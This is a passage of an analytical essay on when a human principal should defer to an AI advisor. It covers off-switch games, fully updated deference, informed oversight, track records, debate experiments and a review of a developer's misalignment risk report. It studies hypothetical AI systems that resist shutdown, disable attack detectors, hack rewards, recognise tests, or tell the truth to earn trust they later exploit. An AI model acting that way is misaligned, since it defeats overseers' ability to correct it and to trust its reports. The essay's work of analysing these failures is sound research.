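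She could change that by using its advice better. If she approved everything it proposed, asking her would be worth 8, the same as acting. If she refused only when she knew something it had missed, asking would be worth more than acting. A principal can therefore keep the final say without loss by following the advisor's judgement by default, provided that the advisor is honest and she can recognise when she knows something it has missed.

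Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the AI's belief about the value of an action follows a normal distribution with mean µ and variance σ², it gains from asking

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |µ| × P(C)

Here π is the probability that she allows an action, given what it is worth to her, and E[π′] measures how steeply that probability rises with the action's value. P(C) is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. Asking her becomes more attractive as the AI grows more uncertain, as long as her decisions track what the action is worth. The paper gives the example of a toddler, whose decisions don't, alone in a self-driving car that would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

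*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that with a fallible human, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible, because it would then ask about everything, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that such an AI soon becomes too inefficient to be useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss from uncertainty was greater when the AI had more actions to choose from, which makes this a less promising way to control a very capable advisor.

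### Should the advisor obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models the advisor as a robot that learns what a person wants over many rounds. In each round she gives an order, sometimes a bad one by mistake. The robot can carry it out, or it can estimate her preferences from all her orders so far and take the action that best fits that estimate.

They prove that if the robot's model of her is correct, the best possible robot does at least as well on average in every round as one that always obeys. It does better only by sometimes disobeying, and it obeys every order only if she never gives a bad one. The more mistakes she makes, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but the robot also learns more slowly because her orders reveal less about her preferences.

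In practice, the advisor's model of what the person cares about will be wrong somewhere. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, each action had ten features that could matter to the human. When the robot's model left some out, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still came out ahead. The engineer may have kept two parts of her network apart because of a contract that is missing from the advisor's model, in which case her refusal would look to the advisor like one of her mistakes.

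They found a partial remedy. A robot that picks the preferences that best explain a person's orders should almost always agree with the first order, because some set of preferences nearly always explains a single order. The robot can therefore obey for the first ten rounds and count how often its model would have led it to obey if each order had been the first. If that count is low, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when no features were missing.

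Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err towards obedience. Their check makes the principal's judgement the default until the advisor has shown that it understands her. It doesn't protect her from an advisor that understands her but has different goals, because the robot in their model always shares her goals.

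### The fully updated advisor

Asking the human is only one way to find out what she wants. Suppose the AI with the 60% chance of being right could study her past decisions until it knew for certain whether she would want the action. It would then act only when the action was good. That policy is worth 6, the same as asking a human who never errs and more than asking one who sometimes does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

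Another Arbital article, *Problem of fully updated deference*, develops this into a general objection. An AI that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to defer only while people know something about the goal that it doesn't. Once it has learned all it can from them, it will pursue whatever it then believes the goal to be. It can also foresee this, so it may resist being switched off today in order to act on its better knowledge later.

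None of this matters if what the AI learns is correct. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so it asks people, who tell it red. That answer removes all its uncertainty, and it goes ahead without ever doubting that it should make paperclips, which is the mistake people needed to correct.

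The same article reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and whose research centre at Berkeley works on such designs. Russell objected that the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the right one from the start. If it learned a slightly wrong goal and people got 99.9% of what they could have had, he argued, they would probably still be far better off than without its help. If it wanted to keep observing people instead of being switched off, it would ask about that too, unless it was sure that observing was harmless.

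Yudkowsky replied that the AI doesn't have to become certain. It stops asking when it no longer expects to learn enough to justify asking, and by then it may still be wrong. He thinks every rule anyone can currently write for learning human values would arrive at something far from them. People would only need to switch off an AI if its rule were imperfect, and in that case they wouldn't be able to.

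They disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong idea of human values that no evidence would correct. Russell gives a good reason to think that a broad range of starting assumptions makes this less likely. But the objection holds even if this is unlikely. People want the final say mostly to protect themselves in case the advisor has learned the wrong values, and an advisor that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it is confident in those values.

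*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programmer's error in describing what people might value can remove the AI's reason to obey a shutdown command. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might not value learning, or might doubt that people's decisions would teach it what they really prefer.

Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on something smaller, such as one short piece of software that people have verified. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the AI several separate objectives in order of priority, so that it considers its task only after satisfying the safety objectives, such as accepting shutdown. The AI would then obey the engineer even when it was confident that she was wrong. In the example where it was 90% sure, obeying her would yield 6 instead of 8. That loss may be worth accepting to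 keep control of an advisor whose values nobody can confirm.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an older or a newer operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether its code suits the older system or the newer one, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

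| | Code for the older system | Code for the newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | +3 | −5 |
| Newer system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she does best to refuse on the older system, where running the code would lose 1 on average, and to approve on the newer one, where it would gain 2. The overall average gain is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the AI runs code for the older system without asking and asks only about code for the newer one. When it asks, she knows the code is for the newer system, so she can safely refuse on the older system and approve on the newer. The best arrangement has the AI act without permission half the time, even though it wants exactly what she wants and she makes no mistakes.

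Garber and colleagues prove that if either party knows everything relevant that the other does, that party can make all the decisions without loss. They also found cases in which telling the human more gives the AI less reason to defer to her. In one example with three operating systems, the AI always asks when she knows only the first digit of the version number, but when she knows the full number, it does better to run one type of code without asking. Letting the AI send her short messages can also make it defer less. In some of their games, adding a single possible message changes the AI's behavior from always asking to almost never asking.

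If the AI could tell her everything it knew, she could safely keep every decision. In the file example, she would approve only the two good combinations, and the result would be worth 2. The engineer's advisor has already tried to tell her everything it knows about the traffic, but she can't follow the explanation. Its knowledge therefore remains private in practice, and she can keep every decision without loss only if she finds some other way to use it.

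## Whether a principal can check advice she could not have produced

A principal who can't follow her advisor's reasoning can sometimes still check its conclusion. Mathematicians did this twice in 2026, checking results that AI had helped find after people had missed them for decades.

### Hard to find, easy to check

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. According to the conjecture, if the output and a rough idea of the input are always enough to work out the exact input, then the output alone is enough.

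On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a rule for lists of three numbers that breaks the conjecture, and credited the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to it. The rule turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can do school arithmetic can confirm that the rule takes (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. The rule must also meet the conjecture's condition that its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2.

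Finding the rule was much harder. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, counts 1,299 coefficients that must vanish from the determinant, while a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the rule, but calls the verification "extremely quick". Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Mathematicians explained the counterexample geometrically only afterwards, and Tao still has no fully satisfying reason why one step works. They could accept the result without the explanation, just as the principal in Wyeth and Demski's gamble can test an input by running the function forwards.

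The other result took more expertise to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than n, so that for any fixed ε above zero it eventually stays below n^(1+ε). In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this (OpenAI, 2026). *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified proof that people have verified, along with comments from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper.

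Most experts had believed the conjecture. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, had thought about it a little and never considered trying to disprove it. A rule of trusting experts' intuition unless someone could prove them wrong would have worked well here, because the proof changed their minds almost at once. If the model had only asserted that the conjecture was false, the rule would have left them with the wrong answer.

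Nobody could have tested the claim by drawing points. The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, so it guarantees twice as many unit distances as points only when the number of points has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and he was soon convinced. Gowers, a Fields Medallist, didn't have the background to assess it in detail. So even in this favourable case, most people who accept the result are trusting other mathematicians.

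Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the hint an expert would need in order to find it. In this case the hint might start with "look for a counterexample" and go on to "take the best known construction and generalize it". He speculates that the whole hint would be fairly short. If so, the model was only a little ahead of the experts, which may help explain why they could check its work so quickly.

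Both results are also counterexamples, and a counterexample can often be shown directly. If the Jacobian conjecture had been true, no set of three inputs could have proved it. Similarly, if the engineer's advisor claims that the new configuration has a hole, it can show her the hole, but a claim that there are none is a claim about every possible attack. A proof checker can't help with that until someone has defined a safe network mathematically.

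### An advisor that disables the alarm

Most advice comes without a proof, so the principal has to judge it in some other way. Christiano uses the term *informed oversight* for the problem of evaluating an action when the AI that chose it knows more about it than the overseer does.

His main example is the danger the engineer faces from an AI that is rewarded whenever no attack appears to have taken place. Disabling the detector may be easier than stopping attacks. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making someone rich might convince her that she has money when she doesn't.

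Watching the AI more closely may not help, because the engineer could record every bit that crosses her network and still not know what the bits do. A small gap in her understanding is enough to hide an attack. This is why Christiano wants the overseer to know everything the AI knows, not just to be more capable overall.

Wei Dai asked why this was a special problem for AI, since people also approve plans of their own that turn out badly. Christiano answered that someone who devises a sophisticated plan usually understands why it works. Any flaw she missed is bad luck, whereas an AI may have chosen its plan because she would miss its flaw. Wei Dai then imagined a person with an imperfect attack detector who tries one countermeasure after another and keeps whatever makes the alarm stop. She might fool herself without an AI. Christiano had already allowed for something like this when he said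 that a really powerful search is dangerous for the same reason, whoever runs it.

This is the selection argument applied to actions instead of arguments. More training doesn't remove the difficulty. It may weed out an AI that gives up some approval to pursue a hidden aim, but it also rewards any AI that finds a mistake in how the overseer awards approval.

Checking costs money too. If evaluating an action costs ten times as much as choosing it, developers must evaluate fewer than one action in ten to keep oversight from dominating their costs. They have to hope that the AI behaves the same way when nobody is evaluating it.

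### What a good record can support

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down thousands of formulas in the early twentieth century, mostly without proofs. Other mathematicians later proved many of them. Someone who had seen enough of these proofs might reasonably have believed his next formula before anyone could prove it.

Christiano uses the example of Ramanujan to ask when a record of true claims justifies trusting a source's claims that nobody can check. It does so if, before any checking, the source was more likely to be truthful in general than to be truthful only in the cases we can check. The record can't show which of these hypotheses is right, because both predict that every checked claim will be true.

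Suppose that before the engineer sees any results, she gives her advisor a 10% chance of being right about everything, a 1% chance of being right only where she can check, and an 89% chance of being right 70% of the time on every kind of claim. She then checks 50 claims and finds that all of them are true. An advisor that is right 70% of the time would manage this about once in 56 million attempts, so she can forget about that possibility. The other two are still 10 to 1, as they were at the start:

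0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

She can be almost certain that the next claim she can check will be right. For claims she can't check, there is a 91% chance that the advisor is right and a 9% chance that it may tell her anything. Another ten thousand successful checks wouldn't change these figures. If she had started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, both figures would stay at 50%.

It was sensible to start by assuming that Ramanujan was very likely to be right in general, because his feeling for formulas had no obvious way of depending on which ones other people would manage to prove. An AI is different because developers can reward correct answers only where they can recognise them, so training selects for being right in the cases they can check. Being right everywhere is one way to achieve that, and perhaps the most natural, but the training doesn't require it.

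Christiano points out that the argument fails altogether if the source tells the truth to earn trust that it means to exploit later. Studying more of the source's statements won't reveal that intention.

The engineer could learn more from claims that her advisor wrongly believed she would never be able to check. If a dishonest advisor would lie about half of these, and she checks ten and finds them all true, the odds in favour of honesty rise from 10 to 1 to about 10,000 to 1. But an advisor that expects her methods of checking to improve will be careful about such claims, so the test works only if the advisor doesn't expect it.

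### Advisor games

If the principal can't tell from one advisor's record whether to believe it, she might get a second advisor to attack what it says. Christiano's advisor games are based on this idea. The judge has two advisors, one friendly and one hostile, and doesn't know which is which. Each proposes a decision, and she can question both before accepting one of the proposals.

Christiano meant the game as a test of whether people can understand an AI's reasoning. Someone who understands why a decision is good should be able to tell it from a bad one from the explanations, without trying both. A program that recognises images would pass if it could convince a blind person that its answers were correct. In medicine, two systems might argue for different diagnoses, cite past cases and point out problems in each other's reasoning. The friendly advisor and the judge's procedure pass only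 if the judge does well whatever the adversary does.

Christiano found that this test is too easy to pass. Suppose the friendly advisor runs a reliable algorithm, A, and the judge decides to trust whichever advisor really ran A. If the advisors disagree about what A produced, they can find where their accounts diverge by comparing them halfway through the computation, then halfway through whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. About 40 rounds are enough to narrow a trillion steps down to one, which the judge can check herself. A cryptographic record called a Merkle tree stops either advisor from changing its account along the way.

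The judge wins every time without understanding anything about the decision. She no longer has to trust the advisor, but she does have to trust A, and the point of the game was that she wouldn't have to trust an algorithm. If A is a trained model with a good record, the argument about Ramanujan applies again.

Christiano listed four possible repairs and wasn't satisfied with any of them:

- Limit the data that the advisors keep from their training, or the time they have to repeat it, so that they can't prove they followed a particular procedure and have to defend the decision itself.
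- Don't tell the judge which algorithm the friendly advisor uses or how well it has performed.
- Make her use a simple way of judging that would work for many algorithms and many tasks.
- Keep the rules, but inspect each solution and reject it if it would stop working once the algorithm broke down.

Hiding the algorithm's record also deprives the judge of evidence, since a good record is some reason to trust its advice. Inspecting solutions by hand requires someone who can already tell whether a judge understood a decision or only trusted its source.

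The principal could test both advisors' models on examples she chooses. But a model can do well on her examples and deliberately fail later. Christiano considered favouring simpler models, since deliberate failure probably makes a model more complicated. He called this "extremely brittle", because an adversary that found a slightly simpler or more accurate model would win.

A good adversary is also hard to build. If researchers build an unusually eloquent friendly advisor and tell the judge to believe the more eloquent side, she will do well until someone builds an equally eloquent adversary. The test is informative only if the adversary can use everything that went into the friendly advisor. Christiano thought it would be a weak warning sign if researchers still could not get advisor games to work as machine learning advanced.

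### Debate in theory

Debate makes it easier to find a good adversary, because developers can use two copies of the same model. Irving and colleagues' original result assumed perfect play, which may require far more computing power than any real model has. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with "doubly-efficient" debate, in which the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation and the judge does less.

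This still leaves the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are too complex for anyone to judge. Suppose one debater defends the configuration change with a 1,000-step argument in which one step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The honest opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking out the wrong step. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because some true conclusions need them.

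Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each of them and doesn't have to say which is false. If the estimator gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right, and mistakes in different steps are independent, the whole argument has a chance of

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The prover can then object only by identifying an estimate that is too low or too high, and the debate continues about that step. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't make a useful objection. But a sound argument can suffer in the same way if it depends on many steps each being almost certain. The engineer's advisor may have such an argument, since its case rests on many faint correlations.

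Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that if the judge makes systematic errors, a dishonest debater may be able to win by exploiting them. They suggested using a varied jury, whose members are less likely to share the same weakness.

### Debate in experiments

In some of the early successful experiments, debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see, which gave the judge evidence to rely on. When the debaters had no such advantage, judges who heard a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered directly. This matters for the engineer because debaters could quote individual entries from her logs, but not a pattern spread across millions of them.

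*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a test with 507 human judges and no hidden passage. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The experimenters arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. In the comparison condition, a single consultant argued for one answer and responded to questions.

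| Judges and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Debate raised people's accuracy from below that level to somewhat above it, and individual judges still chose the wrong answer in more than 40% of cases. The improvement is real, but judges who are wrong that often aren't reliable enough for a decision about a network under attack. On a related question that the models had not debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily have been chance.

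The setup with a single consultant is closest to the engineer's situation. The consultant argued for the false answer as often as the true one, so a judge who always believed it would have been right half the time, and people who could question it were right no more often.

Voting gave the best human results, which is some support for juries. But in panels of similar judges who discussed the question, judges in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The reverse was true in more varied panels.

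The two AI judges began at about 85%, so they had less to gain. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4's decline, which fell just short of statistical significance, is a bad sign for developers who hope to use weaker models as judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports more encouraging results. On claims about COVID-19, debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single consultant lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges with assigned personas reached 78.5% with debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that debate helps people more than a single advisor does, but they leave it unclear when an AI judge can replace people.

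Developers would use debate mostly to train models, and a method that helps a judge today might stop working once models learn to mislead her. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with a single consultant, and with showing the judge only the answer, on tasks where experimenters can check which answer is correct. As its title indicates, debate gives the weaker judge a better basis for rewarding models.

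*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) goes further by training models this way. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), one model's ratings serve as the reward for another. *Reward hacking* means earning a high rating by exploiting the judge's mistakes, as the AI with the disabled detector does. Adding a turn where a model criticises the answer reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF, and most of the benefit emerged during training. However, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training with a weaker judge made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. The two experiments differed in several ways, including whether the debaters had to take assigned sides, so it is too early to say which result is typical.

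### How well developers can establish that a model is honest

All these methods would matter less if developers could show that an advisor was honest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts at something close to this. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes its review.

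Experience with earlier models is a record in Christiano's sense. It supports trust in a new model only if the earlier ones were as well aligned as they seemed and the new one is like them. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. No record can rule out the possibility that a model recognises tests and is truthful only during them.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that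 its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to rely on what the company told them. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say its comments didn't change their conclusions.

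Better access might not have answered the question. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

METR's main reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. It also doesn't help the engineer decide whether to accept the configuration change, because an advisor far too weak to cause a catastrophe could still hide an attack from her monitoring.

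## Disagreements about values

Suppose the engineer finally understands one of her advisor's plans. The plan is to stop the attack by searching the private messages of 40,000 customers for signs of the attackers. She and the advisor agree on how likely the search is to work, what it would reveal and how much damage the attack will do if it continues. The advisor recommends the search, but she thinks it would be wrong.

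When a person and an AI advisor disagree only about values, they expect the same results, so nothing that happens afterwards will show which of them was right. Nobody can measure the advisor's accuracy on moral questions either, because there is no agreed set of correct answers. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has raised this problem about human moral experts. People can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but they have only their existing moral opinions to check a moral expert against.

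An advisor's record on factual questions is little help in settling disagreements about values. Developers can reward correct answers most easily where they can recognise them, so Wei Dai worried that some approaches to alignment would speed up technology much more than philosophy. Dai imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an aligned AI that is very good at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone might prefer that nobody had nuclear weapons, but if several countries could use the AI, those countries would get the weapons sooner.

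Many moral disagreements are partly factual. If the advisor favours the search because it thinks the customers wouldn't mind, the company can ask some of them. Cases are harder when the person and the advisor still disagree after settling the facts.

### Instinct and reflection

In 2018 Dai suggested that people probably have safety problems much like those of AI systems. People's values may give bad results in unfamiliar situations, and other agents may learn to exploit them. Dai counted moral and philosophical reflection among the safeguards people already have.

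Vladimir Slepnev, who comments online as cousin_it, took the opposite view, calling reflection "divergent and unsafe" and saying that low-level instincts are the check on it. In his example, a grand theory of society implies that someone should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but her gut feeling is that killing so many people is wrong.

Dai replied that gut instincts developed in a narrow range of situations and can't be trusted outside it. For example, someone playing a game on a very powerful computer might discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Whether she may shut the game down could depend on whether she saves it first, whether she plans to resume it, whether she could recreate the creatures from the random number that started the game if she can't save it, and whether identical creatures are living in other copies elsewhere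 in the galaxy. She may also owe them happier lives than they would have had naturally. Leaving the game running isn't a safe choice either, because if it is fine to shut it down, she is wasting resources that could do more good.

Another commenter answered some of these questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes the irreversible destruction of unique knowledge and experience. On this view, the player should save the game first, and identical copies are expendable. Dai tested the principle by imagining two isolated computers, each with one creature inside. One creature can press a button to blow up the other computer and earn a small reward. Dai thought the principle would wrongly allow this, because the creature never had access to the other's knowledge and so loses nothing in the explosion. The commenter replied that the principle was meant for more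 realistic cases.

Here Dai used an intuition to reject a theory, in a case at least as strange as the game. The intuition is persuasive because killing someone for a small reward is a familiar wrong, even inside a computer. But people have never had to judge anything much like saving a mind and never restarting it. How far to trust an instinct therefore depends more on whether the act resembles something people already know how to judge than on how strange the setting is.

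Dai later suggested that intuition and deliberate reasoning should act as checks on each other. In a related discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected quick value judgements to be "horribly wrong" outside present circumstances, but thought explicit reasoning might catch the errors. Dai answered that the two often fail at the same time, because people reason towards what they already want, and that one can be confident enough to override the other. Cults and conspiracy theories may be cases where people have learned to bypass both checks. Dai also pointed out that it isn't clear what someone should do when her values leave her confused.

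One possible rule is that a person acts on the advisor's proposal only if it feels right and also holds up to reasoning. If each check misses one bad proposal in five, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in 25. This helps when the advisor makes honest mistakes, but an advisor that searches for proposals that pass both checks will find that one in 25. The rule also blocks good proposals that pass only one check.

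### Trainers and users

Christiano responded to Dai by distinguishing the people who train an AI from the people who use it. In iterated amplification, the trainers teach the AI to reason in a helpful way, and the AI then helps its users get what they really want. Christiano usually imagines the trainer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website.

Developers can choose trainers carefully, teach them to avoid common mistakes, and protect them from manipulation. With a good enough theory of reasoning, developers might not need human trainers at all. They can't replace the users in the same way, because the AI is trying to find out what those users want. A company could put a better engineer in charge of the configuration change and lose nothing. But if the engineer is wondering whether to give up her job to look after her father, a wiser person couldn't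 take her place, because the decision depends on what she wants for her own life.

Users can still be wrong about what they want, and Christiano suggested several ways to help them. Researchers could study what corrupts people's values and build AIs that are especially good at helping people work out what they care about. Designers of potentially manipulative technology could choose safer default settings. People could also give more influence to those who are unusually wise.

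Dai noted that such an AI would obey a user only to a limited extent, and presumably wouldn't help a customer hack into a bank. The trainers' values therefore still restrict what the AI does for everyone else.

### Are people right about human values by definition?

In a 2025 Google DeepMind post about overseeing AI by combining human and AI ratings, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues wrote that humans are by definition more accurate than AI on some questions about human values. In the experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), combining the ratings had worked better than using either alone.

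A critic objected that people aren't consistent enough for this, because they give different answers in different contexts. Someone may even answer a question and then, when asked how such questions should be decided, prefer a method, possibly one that relies on an AI, that gives a different answer.

Bridgers and colleagues agreed that people can be wrong about their own values, for instance when they are in a hurry. But they argued that an action can't be in line with human values if no human would endorse it, even under the best conditions. They conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word, and said they could have called humans the source of information about human values, however hard that information is to get. In their example, people answer a series of questions and an AI turns the answers into a draft constitution. The people criticise the draft, and the AI points out criticisms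 that conflict with what they said earlier.

The revised claim is hard to deny, but it gives much weaker support for deferring to the principal. Suppose the standard is the view the engineer would reach after a month of careful thought. Her first answer to a yes-or-no question matches that view 75% of the time, and the advisor's prediction matches it 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the odds favour the advisor by about 1.9 to 1 when they disagree, even though the standard is her own considered view.

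The claim also covers only *human* values. Deleting the creatures in Dai's game would be in line with human values if every human who thought about it carefully approved, but some philosophers would say it could still be wrong.

The critic went further and argued that a committee of people reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a good enough AI can predict the committee's verdict and act on the prediction, much as Arthur acts on Hugh's predicted ratings. If the prediction is accurate, the people don't need to meet. The critic thought this might even be safer, since nobody can manipulate a committee that exists only in the AI's reasoning.

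Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. People would have to keep checking them, because values change and the AI might drift or behave differently once in use. They could do this with far fewer meetings, though. Suppose the committee meets on 50 proposals out of 1,000, chosen at random after the AI has recorded its predictions. If the AI mispredicts one proposal in ten, these meetings have a 99.5% chance of exposing at least one mistake. The critic's argument therefore supports reducing the committee's work, but not abolishing the committee.

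The argument about manipulation is weaker, because predicting the committee protects it from outsiders but not from the AI that writes the proposals. That AI can also use its predictions to test 500 versions of a proposal and submit the one it predicts the committee will like best. The approval would then mean very little, even if every prediction were correct.

Some decisions also need a person to make them. A registrar doesn't marry a couple because of a prediction that both would say yes. If the customers have a right to refuse the search of their messages, an accurate prediction that they would agree doesn't count as their agreement.

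### What a better-informed self would want

Both sides of that dispute care about what people would think under better conditions than their current ones. Ideal advisor theories in ethics define a person's good in these terms. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for someone is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her situation, and made no errors of reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want a clear drink instead.

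The informed self is giving advice, so what matters is what it wants for the actual person, with all her limitations. Michael Smith similarly argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reason to do whatever their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. In one of his examples, a squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat. If he were fully rational, he would shake his opponent's hand. But he is so angry that he will hit his opponent with the racket if he goes near him, so his rational self would advise him to stay away. Smith also expects that fully rational people would all end up wanting the same things for someone in a given situation. If so, it wouldn't matter whose ideal self an AI consulted.

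These theories base a person's good on her own desires, yet they can favour the advisor's judgement. If the engineer's good is whatever her informed self would want for her, an AI might know it better than she does.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that there may be no fully informed self to consult. To compare all the lives she could lead, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives depend on ignorance of the others. Someone who remembers a hundred different lives can't know what it is like to be a member of an Amish community who has never known anything else. She could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but she would need all her memories back to compare them, and it isn't clear that she could then appreciate each life as she did while living it. Sobel also worried that the informed self might look down on the actual person's life.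 Some people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage, and a vastly better-informed self might feel the same about living as the actual person.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that information changes the person who receives it. To appreciate some lives, a timid person might have to become bold, or a solitary one sociable. The result may be someone with a quite different character, and Rosati asks why the original person should take this new person's wishes as defining her own good.

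An advisor that simulated an informed version of the engineer would run into both problems. Suppose it gives the same facts to 1,000 simulated versions of her in different orders, and 600 of them want her to leave her job while 400 want her to stay. The advisor would mislead her if it said that she would want to leave if she knew more. The DeepMind critic made the related point that people's conclusions depend on things like what they read and how someone frames an argument.

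Lonnie's case avoids these difficulties because he lacks only one or two facts. An advisor can tell him he is dehydrated, and he will probably stop wanting the milk. The theories are most convincing in cases like this, where the principal can quickly become the informed person herself and has no need to defer, and least convincing where she would have to change so much that only a simulation could show what she would want.

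Dai has suggested giving an AI an ultimate goal based on what idealised humans would want, such as people whose brains run as software in a safe, familiar virtual environment. Simulating them would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would start by learning from real people. Shah initially put more trust in people actually in a situation, citing the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who reportedly thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique until he tried it. Christiano replied that idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views, and Shah accepted this.

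A serious drawback of the plan is that real people would lose the final say to idealised versions of themselves. Dai said that the AI should resist any attempt by real people to change its ultimate goal, since something might have corrupted them without the AI being able to tell. If Sobel and Rosati are right, there may be no single answer to what the idealised versions want, and the AI would in effect be choosing one.

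### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Many people feel that there is something wrong with taking anyone's word on a moral question, though few would object if the engineer took a mechanic's word about her brakes. Alison Hills (2009) describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says that Eleanor doesn't understand why. She couldn't explain it to anyone else or work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too, and if she gives up meat, it won't be for the reasons that make eating it wrong.

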